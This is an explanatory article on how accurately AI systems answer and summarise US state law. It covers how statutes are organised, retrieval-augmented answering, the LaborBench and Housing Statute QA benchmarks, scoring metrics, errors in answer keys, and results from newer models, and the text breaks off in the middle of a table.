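# How reliable AI answers and summaries of US state law are, and how they are checked

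## What is a state code, and how does an AI system answer questions from it?

A state code is the collection of statutes in force in one US state, arranged by subject into titles, chapters and sections. Members of the public, lawyers and government offices now ask AI systems about these codes, and the systems reply with a yes or no, a quotation, a paraphrase or a summary. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) reports that legal codes have become so long and complex that in many domains even the government lacks systematic knowledge of the law. A thorough survey of the law in many states might take three months by hand, according to an estimate cited in *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025). An AI system replies in seconds or minutes. The accuracy of its reply depends partly on the software and partly on the legal text it relies on, which is less orderly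 than the word "code" implies.

### How a bill becomes a section

Most bills change the existing code a few words at a time, and legislatures rarely write a code from beginning to end. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *Tools for Understanding a Bill*, a guide for that state's legislators, includes a sample bill that raises a tax credit for people aged sixty-five or older. The bill reprints section 5748.06 of the Ohio Revised Code in full, with "fifty" crossed out and the new word "sixty" underlined. The Ohio Constitution also requires the repeal of the old version of the section, even if only one word differs.

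A bill becomes law when the governor signs it, but it usually takes effect later. Most Ohio acts take effect on the 91st day after they reach the secretary of state. Emergency measures take effect immediately, and legislators can set a later date for some sections of a bill. When there is a delay, the old and new texts both exist for weeks or months, and a person who asks about current law during that time needs the old one.

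Someone then has to fit the new law into the code. In Ohio, the director of the Legislative Service Commission assigns a section number to any general and permanent law that lacks a proper one, under a statute reproduced on FindLaw, a free legal website. Temporary and special laws get no number. The guide's example is an order to the state auditor to audit a canal lands program within sixty days. The order binds like any other statute, but a search of the codified sections would miss it. Texas has a similar gap because some bills create new law without reference to any code section. For those, the Texas Legislative Council's *Reading Statutes and Bills* directs readers to the session laws, the volumes that collect each session's acts in the order they were filed.

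A section number shows where the section is in the code. In Ohio's 5748.081, 57 is the title (taxation), 48 is the chapter, 08 is the section, and the final 1 marks a supplement that the legislature later inserted between two existing sections. Texas codes divide a section further into subsections, subdivisions, paragraphs, subparagraphs and sub-subparagraphs. An Ohio chapter usually opens with definitions, followed by the main rules and then administrative provisions, exceptions and penalties. Rules for interpreting the whole code are in a separate volume of general provisions.

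This layout saves repetition, but it means that few sections make sense alone. The credit in the Ohio sample applies to "each return required to be filed under section 5748.08", so a reader has to open that section to learn which returns count. RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Stanford group that built a statute-search tool called STARA, describes an even more basic difficulty, which is that many subsections are only fragments of a sentence that begins in the parent provision.

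### Which text is the law

Statutes are only part of state law. A legislature often decides the main points and leaves the details to an agency, which writes regulations, also called rules. *What are State Rules?*, by New Mexico's records administrator, Hendricks, gives an example. A statute created the New Mexico Register, the state's official rules publication, and set its contents and frequency, while agency rules cover how to submit material and what publication costs. Validly adopted rules have the force of law, as the Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau's *Administrative Agency Rules* (2002) explains, but a statute prevails over a conflicting rule. Rules are collected in a separate administrative code, so a system that searches only statutes can miss details a person needs.

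Judges decide what a disputed phrase in a statute means, and they sometimes strike a statute down, but the words in the code may stay the same. The State Bar of Michigan warns that interpreting a statute takes more than finding its text. An AI answer can quote a section word for word and still misstate the law if a court has since narrowed that section.

A state's code can exist in several versions. Lewis & Clark Law Library's *Statutes Research Guide* lists three for Oregon, an official one from the state and two annotated commercial ones from Westlaw and Lexis. The version on a legislature's website may not be the official one. The Idaho Legislature's *Legislature Site Disclaimer* cautions that the site may be out of date between updates and that Lexis publishes the official copies. In Ohio, by contrast, the Legislative Service Commission is by law the official publisher of the online code.

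An official code can also include text that is not law. Georgia's code, for example, prints annotations beneath each provision that summarize court decisions and attorney general opinions and list law review articles. A division of LexisNexis drafted them under the supervision of a state commission. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc.* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court majority held that Georgia could not claim copyright in these annotations, which it described as non-binding. Under a Georgia statute reproduced by FindLaw, the legislature enacted the statutory text and its numbering, but not the headings, cross-references, history lines, editorial notes or effective-date notes.

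Software that copies a web page as plain text can easily lose that boundary. Removing everything unofficial would also be a mistake, because some of the notes are important. Justia's *2025 Arkansas Code* (2025), an unofficial copy on another free legal website, has one chapter in which the note "[Effective January 1, 2026.]" follows every section heading. Without the note, a reader in 2025 would have taken the chapter for current law. The chapter is Arkansas's version of the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act, a model law that requires states to authenticate their official online legal texts. The American Association of Law Libraries' *UELMA Enactments* lists 22 other states that have adopted it. Coverage varies by state. The Texas entry, for example, includes session laws and agency rules but does not mention the codes.

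Free copies of state codes come with warnings. FindLaw tells readers to verify a section with the state legislature before relying on it, and Justia's *2011 Vermont Code* (2011) has a notice saying that Vermont may have more current or accurate information. Researchers still use these copies because states publish their codes in many different digital formats.

### How much text there is

Hariri and Ho collected Justia's 2023 copies of all fifty state codes into a corpus named StateCodes. It holds 488 million words of statute in 1.8 million sections. The average section has 265 words and the longest has 332,000. Illinois has about 4,700 sections and California nearly 160,000.

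Some of that spread probably comes from how the website divides its pages. A section of 332,000 words would be longer than most novels, so a few of these units may well be whole acts. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, also used Justia, with mostly 2021 texts, and their smallest jurisdiction had 10,676 passages. They note that Justia's coverage of state law is incomplete. StateCodes also includes regulations from 45 states, which add 268 million words.

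### From question to answer

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing by having it predict the next token and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. That writing includes statutes and articles about them, so a model can often answer a legal question from what it learned in training. It then has no copy of the code to consult, and its knowledge stops at the end of its training. Zheng and colleagues give this as one reason why legal developers supply documents to the model. The other is that models tend to hallucinate, or produce statements with no basis in fact.

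The usual way to supply the documents is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software first finds passages that seem relevant, and the model then writes an answer with those passages in front of it. A short invented statute makes the steps easier to follow:

> § 8-12. Late fees. (a) In this section, "late fee" means any charge for overdue rent. (b) A landlord may not charge a late fee until rent is five days overdue. (c) Subsection (b) does not apply to a rental by the week.

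A tenant asks: "My landlord added a $40 penalty when I paid two days late. Is that allowed?"

**Splitting.** The software cuts the code into passages. Hariri and Ho tested RAG on state unemployment insurance law with a question set called LaborBench. They used passages of 1,000 tokens (very roughly 750 words), each overlapping the next by 200 tokens, which keeps most sentences near a cut whole in at least one passage. No passage ran across two sections. They had already narrowed the corpus to unemployment insurance, which took some hand labeling because states use different names for it. Kansas, for example, has an "Employment Security Act" and Florida has "Reemployment Assistance".

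**Ranking.** The system next scores every passage against the question. An older method, BM25, does this by counting shared words. It gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, adds a little for repetition, and somewhat lowers the scores of long passages. Apart from words like "a" and "is", the tenant's question shares only "landlord", "days" and "late" with § 8-12. The word "penalty" in the question adds nothing to that section's score, and may raise the scores of criminal statutes instead. Such mismatches are normal in law. Zheng and colleagues measured word overlap between questions about state housing law and the statutes that answer them, on a scale where 0 means no words in common. The average was below 0.1, compared with 0.27 for Natural Questions, a general question-answering test.

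Embeddings are meant to close that gap. A second model turns each text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It has been trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. To compare two texts, the software multiplies their lists position by position and adds up the results to get a similarity score. If the lists had only two numbers, the tenant's question might be (0.9, 0.1), the late-fee section (0.8, 0.3) and a section on criminal penalties (0.1, 0.9). The late-fee section would then score 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, and the criminal one 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

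**Passing on the best matches.** Hariri and Ho took the five highest-scoring passages and gave the model the full section around each one, with its title and web address. This includes any exception further down the same section as a rule, but not a definition in another section, which is where Ohio's drafters would normally put it. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, in which STARA attaches definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each provision before a language model assesses its relevance.

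**Writing the answer.** In one of Hariri and Ho's examples, the question was whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from the Federal Unemployment Tax Act. The software supplied Alaska's definitions section, and the model concluded from it that the definitions differ. The federal test is 20 weeks of employment or $1,500 in payroll, whereas the US Department of Labor's comparison of state laws gives Alaska's minimum as "any time". A second prompt then had the model restate its answer as true or false, with space for the web address of a supporting section. The model chooses which section to cite. The software can check the reply's format, but nothing at this step tests whether the cited section supports the answer.

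### Correct, faithful and complete

Under § 8-12, the landlord has charged the tenant too early if the lease runs by the year. An AI system could reach that answer but cite § 8-30, which covers security deposits. The answer would be correct, meaning that it states the law as it is, but not faithful, because the cited text does not support it. The tenant could not use that citation to show the landlord the rule. Hariri and Ho report cases of this kind, in which the model gave the right true-or-false answer but cited the wrong section as proof.

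The reverse happens when an answer is faithful to the system's text but wrong about the law because that text is out of date. If the legislature shortened the five days to one, effective last month, a system working from last year's copy would still tell the tenant that the landlord had to wait five days. It could quote its copy of § 8-12 accurately and cite the section properly, so comparing the answer with that copy would not reveal the error.

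A complete answer includes the conditions and exceptions its conclusion depends on. The answer "A landlord may not charge a late fee until rent is five days overdue" repeats subsection (b) word for word and is correct for a tenant with a yearly lease, but the question did not mention the kind of lease. A tenant who rents by the week falls under subsection (c) and would wrongly believe that the rule protects them. To be safe for both tenants, the system has to include the exception in its answer or first ask how the tenant rents.

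## How is a right answer established and scored?

Testers score a system's answers about state law by comparing them with an answer key made by people. A lawyer can answer one question by looking up the statute, but answering thousands of questions across fifty states takes far longer, so testers usually look for an existing survey that lawyers made for another purpose. LaborBench, which covers unemployment insurance, and Housing Statute QA, which covers eviction, were both built this way.

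### From a government table to a test question

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance program within a federal framework, and the US Department of Labor publishes a yearly comparison of the state laws. *Comparison of State Unemployment Laws 2022* (2022) covers topics such as which workers are covered, who qualifies for benefits and how states pay for them, and it reflects laws enacted as of January 1, 2022. Hariri and Ho built LaborBench from the 2023 edition. About half a dozen lawyers spend roughly six months on the comparison, which has about 200 pages and 86 tables. Most tables have 53 rows, for the fifty states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands.

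Hariri and Ho converted the tables into questions in a mostly mechanical way. Each column heading became a question with a blank for the state, the text just before the table became background for the question, and each cell became an answer. For example, one table covers whether people on benefits can choose to have state income tax withheld from their payments. Hariri and Ho wrote one question from its heading and filled in each state's name. They moved footnotes out of the cells and stored them separately. This produced about 3,700 questions, with answers in words, numbers or yes/no.

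They also made a set with only yes/no answers, adding 1,272 questions drawn from 20 of the tables. The Department's table of employer definitions lists only the states that depart from the rule in the Federal Unemployment Tax Act (FUTA). It became questions like these:

| Entry in the Department's table | Question | Answer in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska: any time | Does Alaska define "employer" differently from FUTA? | Yes |
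| Arkansas: 1 employee | Does Arkansas define "employer" differently from FUTA? | Yes |
| California: over $100 | Does California define "employer" differently from FUTA? | Yes |
| Alabama: no entry | Does Alabama define "employer" differently from FUTA? | No |

Hariri and Ho inferred the "no" for Alabama because the Department's lawyers listed no entry for it in their table. This is reasonable as long as the table is complete. But if the lawyers overlooked a state's law, the answer key also has a "no" for that state, and a system that finds the law is marked wrong.

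### From an eviction database to a test question

Zheng and colleagues made Housing Statute QA from the Eviction Laws Database of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the United States. Legally trained researchers and students had searched each jurisdiction's housing law by hand to answer a set of questions, and recorded their answers with citations. Zheng and colleagues kept the yes-or-no questions and split each multiple-choice question into one yes-or-no question per option. For example, a question about which of five types of landlord a state's eviction law explicitly regulates became five questions, one of which asks whether the law explicitly regulates floating home landlords. They dropped the questions with free-text answers because such answers are hard to mark.

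The researchers then matched the database's citations to statute texts from Justia. This gave them 6,853 questions with at least one supporting statute each, and a collection of 1,837,403 passages to search. They could not identify a supporting statute for another 9,297 questions. They released those separately because they can be used to test whether a system answers correctly, but not whether it finds the right statute.

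Housing Statute QA's citations are an advantage over LaborBench because a program can use them to check, for every question, whether a model cited the right section. The Department did not release citations for its tables, so Hariri and Ho had to find the right sections themselves to check LaborBench outputs, and they did this for a random sample of only 30.

Splitting the multiple-choice questions made the citations less precise, though. All five landlord questions keep every statute cited for the original, even though a statute about mobile homes may not apply to floating homes. Zheng and colleagues therefore report both a strict count, which requires a search to find all the cited statutes, and a lenient count, which requires only one. BM25, a word-matching search method, succeeded on 18% of questions by the strict count and 41% by the lenient one when it returned its ten top-ranked passages.

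### What a yes or no leaves out

Yes/no answers are easy to mark because a program only has to compare two values. Of the more than 20,000 results that Hariri and Ho collected, fewer than 20 did not come back as true or false.

The answer key leaves out most of what the lawyers recorded. California's test for an employer is a payroll over $100 and Arkansas's is a single employee, but the key has "yes" for both. A model could answer "yes" for California based on a wrong threshold, such as $1,000, and still get full marks.

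The yes/no key also leaves out conditions. To decide whether someone has earned enough to claim benefits, a state looks at wages in a "base period", usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. Many states offer an alternative period to people who fall short. According to Afane and colleagues, Massachusetts uses the last three quarters plus any weeks worked in the quarter of the claim. It also lets people choose that period if it raises their weekly benefit by at least 10%. The key records all this only as "yes", so a system could give that one-word answer and be correct, even though it would tell a person about to file a claim very little.

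The true-or-false format also doesn't let a system decline to answer. In one experiment, Hariri and Ho instructed the model to infer "false" if none of the retrieved sections seemed relevant. A "false" could then mean either that the state has no such rule or that the search failed to find it. A system can also get about half the answers right by guessing at random.

### Marking answers in free text

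People who ask about the law usually want an explanation, so some testers mark whole answers instead. In *Experimenting with Legal AI Solutions*, Li, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2024) marked answers to 323 questions that people had posted on a Reddit legal advice forum. Law professors and law students wrote a short answer to each question, with a citation. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 then compared each system's answer with the expert's and labeled it "factual", or "not factual" if it contradicted the expert on a fact.

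In one case, a sixteen-year-old's car door flew open and hit another car, and the teenager left. The expert called this kind of incident a hit and run. One system found a web page with the claim that damage under $2,000 does not require police involvement, and told the teenager that the collision might not need reporting. Li and colleagues present this as a factual error. Another system, which used a smaller collection of vetted legal sources, matched the expert's answer.

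A method like this can mark the kind of answer people actually read, but it could pass a vague reply that advises the teenager to see a lawyer, since that contradicts nothing, or an answer that leaves out an important exception. The expert answers have problems too. In the car case, the expert describes a collision in which the other driver flees, but the person asking was the one who left. The experts also applied Canadian law, so a reply that is right for a poster in Ohio could fail.

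The marker is also a language model and can make mistakes. In this test, GPT-4-turbo, a close relative of the marker, contradicted the experts least often. It may have been the best model, or the marker may have missed some of its errors, since related models can share misunderstandings. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Yes/no tests usually have four scores. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the true answer is yes for 40 of them and no for 60. System A answers yes 50 times and is right on 32 of those. The other 18 are false positives, where it reports a rule the state does not have. It also misses 8 real rules (false negatives) and correctly answers no 42 times.

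**Accuracy** is the share of all answers that are right. For System A this is (32 + 42) / 100 = 74%.

**Precision** is the share of a system's yes answers that are right. For System A, it is 32 / 50 = 0.64, so a reader could expect about a third of the entries in its list of states to be wrong.

**Recall** is the share of true yes cases that the AI finds, or 32 / 40 = 0.80. Its list would leave out one in five of the states that have the rule.

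**F1** combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a system must do well on both to get a high F1. The table compares System A with a more cautious System B and with two systems that give answers without using the question.

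| | Right yes | False positive | False negative | Right no | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 32 | 18 | 8 | 42 | 74% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| System B | 12 | 3 | 28 | 57 | 69% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Always yes | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Always no | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60% | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |

System B is far more accurate than a system that always says yes, but its F1 is lower because F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers. Which score matters more depends on the use. A lawyer who plans to check every state on the list may accept false positives, since she will catch them when she reads the cited statutes, but she will have no citation to check for a state the list leaves out.

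F1 also depends on how the tester words the question. If the tester reworded the same 100 questions to ask whether a state *lacks* the rule, the yes and no answers would swap. System A would give the same information and its accuracy would stay at 74%, but its F1 would rise from 0.71 to 0.76.

A gap of one or two percentage points in accuracy between systems could be chance, because the standard errors Hariri and Ho report are mostly a little over one point. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the test repeats the same questions for many states, and a model that misunderstands a question is likely to get it wrong for many of them.

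### The always-yes baseline

A score needs something to compare it with, and the always-yes system is a common choice because its F1 is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the share of questions whose true answer is yes. A system that always says yes finds every true yes, so its recall is 1. The share of its yeses that are right is *p*, so its precision is *p*. Therefore:

F1 = 2 × *p* × 1 / (*p* + 1) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

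If half the true answers on a test are yes, answering yes to every question gives an F1 of 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. A system with an F1 of 0.67 on that test therefore scores no better than one that always answers yes.

Afane and colleagues use this baseline in their 2026 study of LaborBench, but they give it as 73% in the introduction and 0.67 in the results table. By the formula, a baseline of 0.67 means that half the true answers are yes, and 0.73 means that about 57% are.

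Neither share fits the scores of the other systems in the table. Westlaw's AI survey tool is the clearest case. Its precision is 0.50, so it has as many false yeses as correct ones. Its total errors, which also include the yeses it missed, therefore equal the number of cases where the true answer is yes. Its accuracy is 58%, so it got 42% of cases wrong, and about 42% of the true answers must be yes. The rows for the other systems, before any correction, give almost the same result. With *p* at 0.42, the always-yes system would score 0.59.

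The difference affects one of the paper's conclusions. Afane and colleagues write that both commercial tools they tested had lower F1 scores than the baseline. Westlaw's tool scored 0.64, which is below the baseline scores of 0.67 and 0.73 but above the baseline score of 0.59. The LexisNexis tool scored below all three.

### When the answer key is wrong

Afane and colleagues ran the statute-search tool STARA on 1,647 yes/no questions from LaborBench. In 181 cases, STARA returned yes where the answer key has no. These would normally count as false positives, but STARA cites the provision behind each yes, so the researchers could check the statute itself.

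The researchers began with a few question types, including one about self-employment assistance, which lets unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. The Department listed ten states with such a program or a law authorizing one. STARA found nine of them and named five more. Maryland and Vermont had active programs, California and Washington had laws authorizing one, and Minnesota ran a program under another name that the researchers judged equivalent.

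Another question was which states can take money out of unemployment benefits to recover food stamps paid in error. STARA listed two states that were not in the Department's table, Michigan and West Virginia. It was wrong about Michigan, where the section it cited only authorizes sharing information with the US Department of Agriculture. But the Department's lawyers had missed West Virginia, where W. Va. Code § 21A-6-17 authorizes the commissioner to deduct and withhold unemployment compensation for this purpose.

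The researchers then checked all 181 cases by hand and concluded that 135 were real provisions missing from the Department's comparison. Another 44 were reasoning errors by STARA, and in the last two it had cited a different state's law. Counting the 135 as correct raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%.

The largest group of gaps concerned waivers, which let a state forgive overpaid benefits. For example, the Department listed only financial hardship as a ground for waiver in California, but section 1375 of the state's unemployment code also covers some overpayments that an employer induced and some that would be unfair to recover. Michigan had nine gaps in 31 questions, while Arizona and Kentucky had none.

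Afane and colleagues suggest several reasons why experts would miss so much. States use different words for the same idea, so a keyword search can fail. A rule may also be in a definition or behind a cross-reference, and fifty codes are a lot to read. These reasons are plausible, but some of the gaps may have another cause. The Department's lawyers filled in tables under their own headings, and Hariri and Ho wrote the yes/no questions afterwards. On one question, about retirement payments, the audit found 16 states that the Department had left out. So many omissions on a single point may mean that the lawyers were using a narrower test.

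Colorado is one of the 16. Its statute reduces unemployment benefits by the amount of a pension that a recent employer contributed to. Afane and colleagues infer that other pensions do not reduce benefits, which seems sensible, but a lawyer looking for a statute that expressly excludes those pensions could reasonably have left Colorado out. Leaving out West Virginia is much harder to justify, because its section expressly grants the power.

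These gaps also matter outside the benchmark because other people use the Department's comparison as a reference. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Compensation, Strikes and Lockouts in 2025* refers readers to tables in the comparison's 2023 edition for how states treat workers involved in a labor dispute.

### How far to trust the correction

Anyone can look up the statutes the audit cites, and the clearest of them leave little doubt that the answer key had gaps. The corrected score of 92% is less certain.

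One reason is that the check could raise STARA's score but could not lower it. The researchers reopened the cases in which STARA's answer was yes and the key's was no, so STARA's answers could only stay wrong or be changed to right. They did not systematically recheck the cases in which both answers were no. If STARA and the Department's lawyers overlooked the same provision, STARA's answer still counts as correct. Afane and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

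The other systems did not get the same treatment. Westlaw's tool had 596 apparent false positives and the LexisNexis tool, Lexis+ AI, had 97. The researchers judged a full check of Westlaw's long answers impractical, so they compared the three systems on three question types:

| System | Apparent false positives checked | Real provisions |
|---|---|---|
| STARA | 9 | 7 |
| Lexis+ AI | 8 | 3 |
| Westlaw AI | 47 | 5 |

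The sample supports the paper's claim that most of Westlaw's extra yes answers were plain mistakes. However, the sample is small and the count is not entirely consistent: the summary lists one of Westlaw's 12 answers about alternative base periods as a real provision, while the paper's appendix lists all 12 as wrong.

A corrected key would also change every system's score, and not always upward. A system would gain a mark for each of the 135 provisions it had answered yes to and lose one for each it had answered no to. Lexis+ AI had only 97 apparent false positives, so it answered yes to at most 97 of the 135, and at least 38 of its no answers that are now marked correct would become errors. Until someone marks all the systems against the new key, the fair comparison is between their uncorrected scores, where STARA has 83%.

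The corrected key may also explain part of the puzzle about the baseline. If 42% of the 1,647 answers were originally yes, that is about 692, and adding 135 brings the total to 827, or about half. The always-yes score of 0.67 in the table would then be right for the corrected key, while the commercial tools' scores beside it come from the old key. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, and it does not explain the 0.73.

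The people who checked the answers were not independent of STARA. Daniel Ho co-wrote this audit and the papers that introduced STARA and LaborBench, and the audit discloses that some of its authors helped develop STARA. The reviewers also worked from STARA's answers, each with an argument and a citation for answering yes. This doesn't mean they were wrong about West Virginia, but it matters more for close calls, such as whether Minnesota's program is equivalent to the ones the Department listed.

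Some of the remaining errors perhaps should not count against STARA. Many of the 44 reasoning errors involve old rules that are still printed in the code. Michigan's statute, for instance, includes a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000. STARA reported the formula and noted the date, but the question did not make clear whether an expired rule should count. Some of STARA's misses occurred because the Department's tables include rules from regulations or agency interpretations, while STARA searched only statutes in this test. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, for example, the rules that let people on benefits look for only part-time work are in regulations or policy documents.

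## How accurate are general-purpose models on state law?

Hariri and Ho published the first LaborBench scores in 2025. The scores cover five models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are out of date. They are still useful because three of the models answered the same questions with and without the statutes provided.

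### The first LaborBench experiment

Hariri and Ho tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 on yes/no questions about state unemployment insurance. The three models' mean accuracy was 0.54 when they answered from memory and 0.66 when they were given retrieved sections of the state's law. The mean with retrieval is also 0.66 when it includes Claude and Llama, which answered only with retrieval.

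| Model (memory → retrieval) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.51 → 0.65 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 0.76 → 0.89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.56 → 0.70 | 0.42 → 0.65 | 0.11 → 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.53 → 0.64 | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.85 |

A program that always answered no would beat an accuracy of 0.54. About 42% of the answers in the key are yes, so it would score 0.58, more than any of the three models scored from memory. The models differed mostly in how often they answered yes. Their precision and recall imply that GPT-4o mini did so on about 70% of the questions and Gemini on about 11%. Overall, a yes from memory was right about 45% of the time, compared with 42% for picking states at random, so the models were little better than chance at identifying which states had which rules.

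Retrieval raised mean recall from 0.52 to 0.81, but precision only from 0.45 to 0.57. Much of the rise in recall came from Gemini, which no longer answered no to nearly every question. At that precision, about four in ten of the states that a system lists as having a rule do not have it according to the key. Some of these apparent errors were probably real provisions missing from the key, like those the later audit of STARA found, but others were misreadings. For example, Gemini compared the Colorado and federal definitions of an employer, which both set the threshold at 20 days on which someone worked, each in a different week. Gemini reported the threshold as 20 days for Colorado and 20 weeks for the federal law, although the two texts are nearly identical.

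Asking the models to reason step by step and cite a section raised accuracy only from 0.66 to 0.67. In this setup, the model was told to infer "false" when no retrieved section seemed relevant, which happened for almost a fifth of the questions. Among those questions, it identified only 12% of the cases where the correct answer was yes.

Hariri and Ho also checked the citations in 30 randomly chosen outputs by hand. The right section was among the top five search results 93% of the time, but the model cited it only 73% of the time. With so few outputs, the true citation rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 85%. Even when the model cited the right section, its yes-or-no answer was correct only 79% of the time. The search was therefore a decent research aid, but the model was less reliable.

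### Differences between states

Scores varied widely by state. With retrieval, mean F1 ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. Without retrieval, it ranged from 0.32 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi. Retrieval added 0.30 to Idaho's score but only 0.05 to California's.

Hariri and Ho tested 2,970 measures of state politics and institutions, and none predicted the gain from retrieval after they corrected for running so many tests. However, states with smaller populations tended to gain more, with a correlation of −0.40, or −0.58 without Texas, an outlier. Perhaps people write less about the laws of small states, so models learn less about them in training and gain more from being given the text, but the experiment did not test this.

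A state's rank depends on more than how well AI handles its law, so a high rank doesn't mean AI is safe to use there. F1 rises with the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. A system that always says yes would score 0.46 in a state where that share is 30% and 0.75 where it is 60%. Each state also has few questions, and the answer key is better for some states than for others. The audit by Afane and colleagues found only one missing provision for top-scoring Arkansas and nine for Michigan, so part of the spread in scores may come from the Department of Labor's tables.

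### Eviction law with and without the statute

Housing Statute QA gives a similar picture for another field of law. Zheng and colleagues tested the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini and a small open model, Llama 3 8B, under several conditions:

| What the model had | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 59% |
| A rule that GPT-3.5 wrote from memory | 69% | 70% |
| Retrieved statutes (best result) | 72% | 70% |
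| The statutes cited in the answer key | 78% | 75% |

Retrieval raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 24 points, but most of that gain did not require a statute. In the second condition, an older model, GPT-3.5, wrote a short statement of its best guess at the applicable rule. Its prompt told it to fall back on typical eviction law if it could not provide the state's own. With only that statement, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 48% to 69%, and Llama's improved as much as it did with real statutes.

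One explanation is that eviction laws are similar enough for a typical rule to give the right answer in most states. Another is that the models answered the bare question less accurately than they could have. Either way, 48% probably understates how much GPT-4o mini had learned about these laws, and 72% is weaker evidence than it seems of how well the model read the statutes. A tenant in a state with an unusual rule would get the typical answer with no warning that it was wrong.

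Even when given the right statutes, GPT-4o mini answered more than a fifth of the questions incorrectly, as the last row of the table shows. Flaws in the test may account for some of these errors, since not every statute in the answer key is relevant to its question, but probably not all of them.

### What 2026 models can do

Searches of research papers in December 2026 found no score for a 2026 general-purpose model on LaborBench or Housing Statute QA. Afane and colleagues reran LaborBench, but on specialized legal research tools. The best evidence on newer general-purpose models comes from tests of other countries' law. Those tests can show how much models have improved, but not how accurate they are on US state law.

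*GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models with the version of GPT-4o mini used in the two US tests. The test covers 32 models and 200 German provisions. Each model had to give the exact wording of each provision from its name and number, with no text to consult. German courts cite half of the provisions especially often, and the other half come up often in the solutions to a set of practice exams. The score measures overlap with the official wording, with 100 for a perfect copy. On the provisions that courts cite most, GPT-4o mini scored 16, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 70 and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.

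That is a large improvement, but 24 of the 32 models still scored below 30 on the exam provisions. The exam provisions are also some of the most quoted in German law. A section of Idaho's unemployment code appears in far fewer documents, so a model that can recite German court procedure may still not know it.

An answer can also get a high overlap score despite a serious error. The method finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the length of each text. For example, the invented rule "A landlord may not charge a late fee until rent is five days overdue" has fourteen words. A model that left out "not" would match the other thirteen and score 96, while stating the opposite of the law.

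Zubaer and colleagues also had the models write full legal opinions on 81 exam cases. When seven open models wrote them again with the text of the statutes cited in the reference solutions, their scores rose by only 2 to 6 points out of 100. Statute text made a bigger difference in the US tests, probably because a yes/no question often depends on one or two provisions. The German reference solutions cite 52 provisions on average, and the writer has to spot the issues and apply each rule to the facts. The comparison is limited because it did not include Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash, and because three AI models graded the opinions without any human grades to compare against.

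Reciting a named provision is also easier than knowing which provision answers a question. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, Cengiz (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small 2026 model, on the harder skill, using 300 questions from Poland's 2024 and 2025 entrance exams for legal traineeships. Each question names the relevant act and has three options, and the official key gives the correct option and the article that supports it.

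| What the model had | Right option | Right article cited |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 92.7% | 47.0% |
| The right article | 94.3% | 70.3% |
| Random articles from the right act | not reported | 37.7% |

Answering from memory, the model chose the right option 278 times but named the right article only 141 times, so at least 137 of its correct answers lacked the correct legal basis. This gap between correctness and faithfulness appeared in a much newer model than those in the US tests. A lawyer who saw only the 93% accuracy score would not know that about half of the citations were wrong.

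The answer score may overstate the model's ability, because the model can rule out implausible options and may have seen the exams and their keys, which are public, in training. The 70.3% citation score is a little harsh, because it covers all 300 questions, including 36 for which Cengiz had no article to supply. If the model got all 36 of those citations wrong, it got 80% of the other 264 right, which is the highest its rate on them could be. However, the citation scoring was lenient in ignoring subdivisions, which 69% of the official references specify.

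In the last row of the table, giving the model random articles from the right act made its citations about nine points worse than giving it no text. The model apparently replaced articles it had remembered correctly with wrong ones that looked relevant. A legal search tool therefore helps when it retrieves the right section, but can make citations worse if it retrieves another section of the same act.

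### Law that changed after training

Better memory cannot help with a statute that a legislature amended after the model's training ended. It may even hurt, because a model that reproduces the old section accurately is likely to apply it. The US tests do not measure this problem. LaborBench pairs a 2023 answer key with 2023 statutes, and the models tested on it are newer. Most of the statutes in Housing Statute QA date from 2021, so an answer that correctly reflects a 2023 amendment could be marked wrong.

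Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, measured the problem directly for German federal law. They looked for provisions whose substance had changed after November 1, 2024, and had an AI model write short cases in which the change decides the outcome. Two senior law students and a lawyer reviewed the full set of questions and rejected more than half. In one case they kept, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email on February 20, 2025. Such objections needed a handwritten signature until January 1, 2025, when email became sufficient, so the tenant's objection is valid.

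Prior and colleagues put 115 such questions to two models whose training data ended before the changes. The table shows how often each reached the right outcome:

| | Memory | Web search | Statutes in force on the date of the case |
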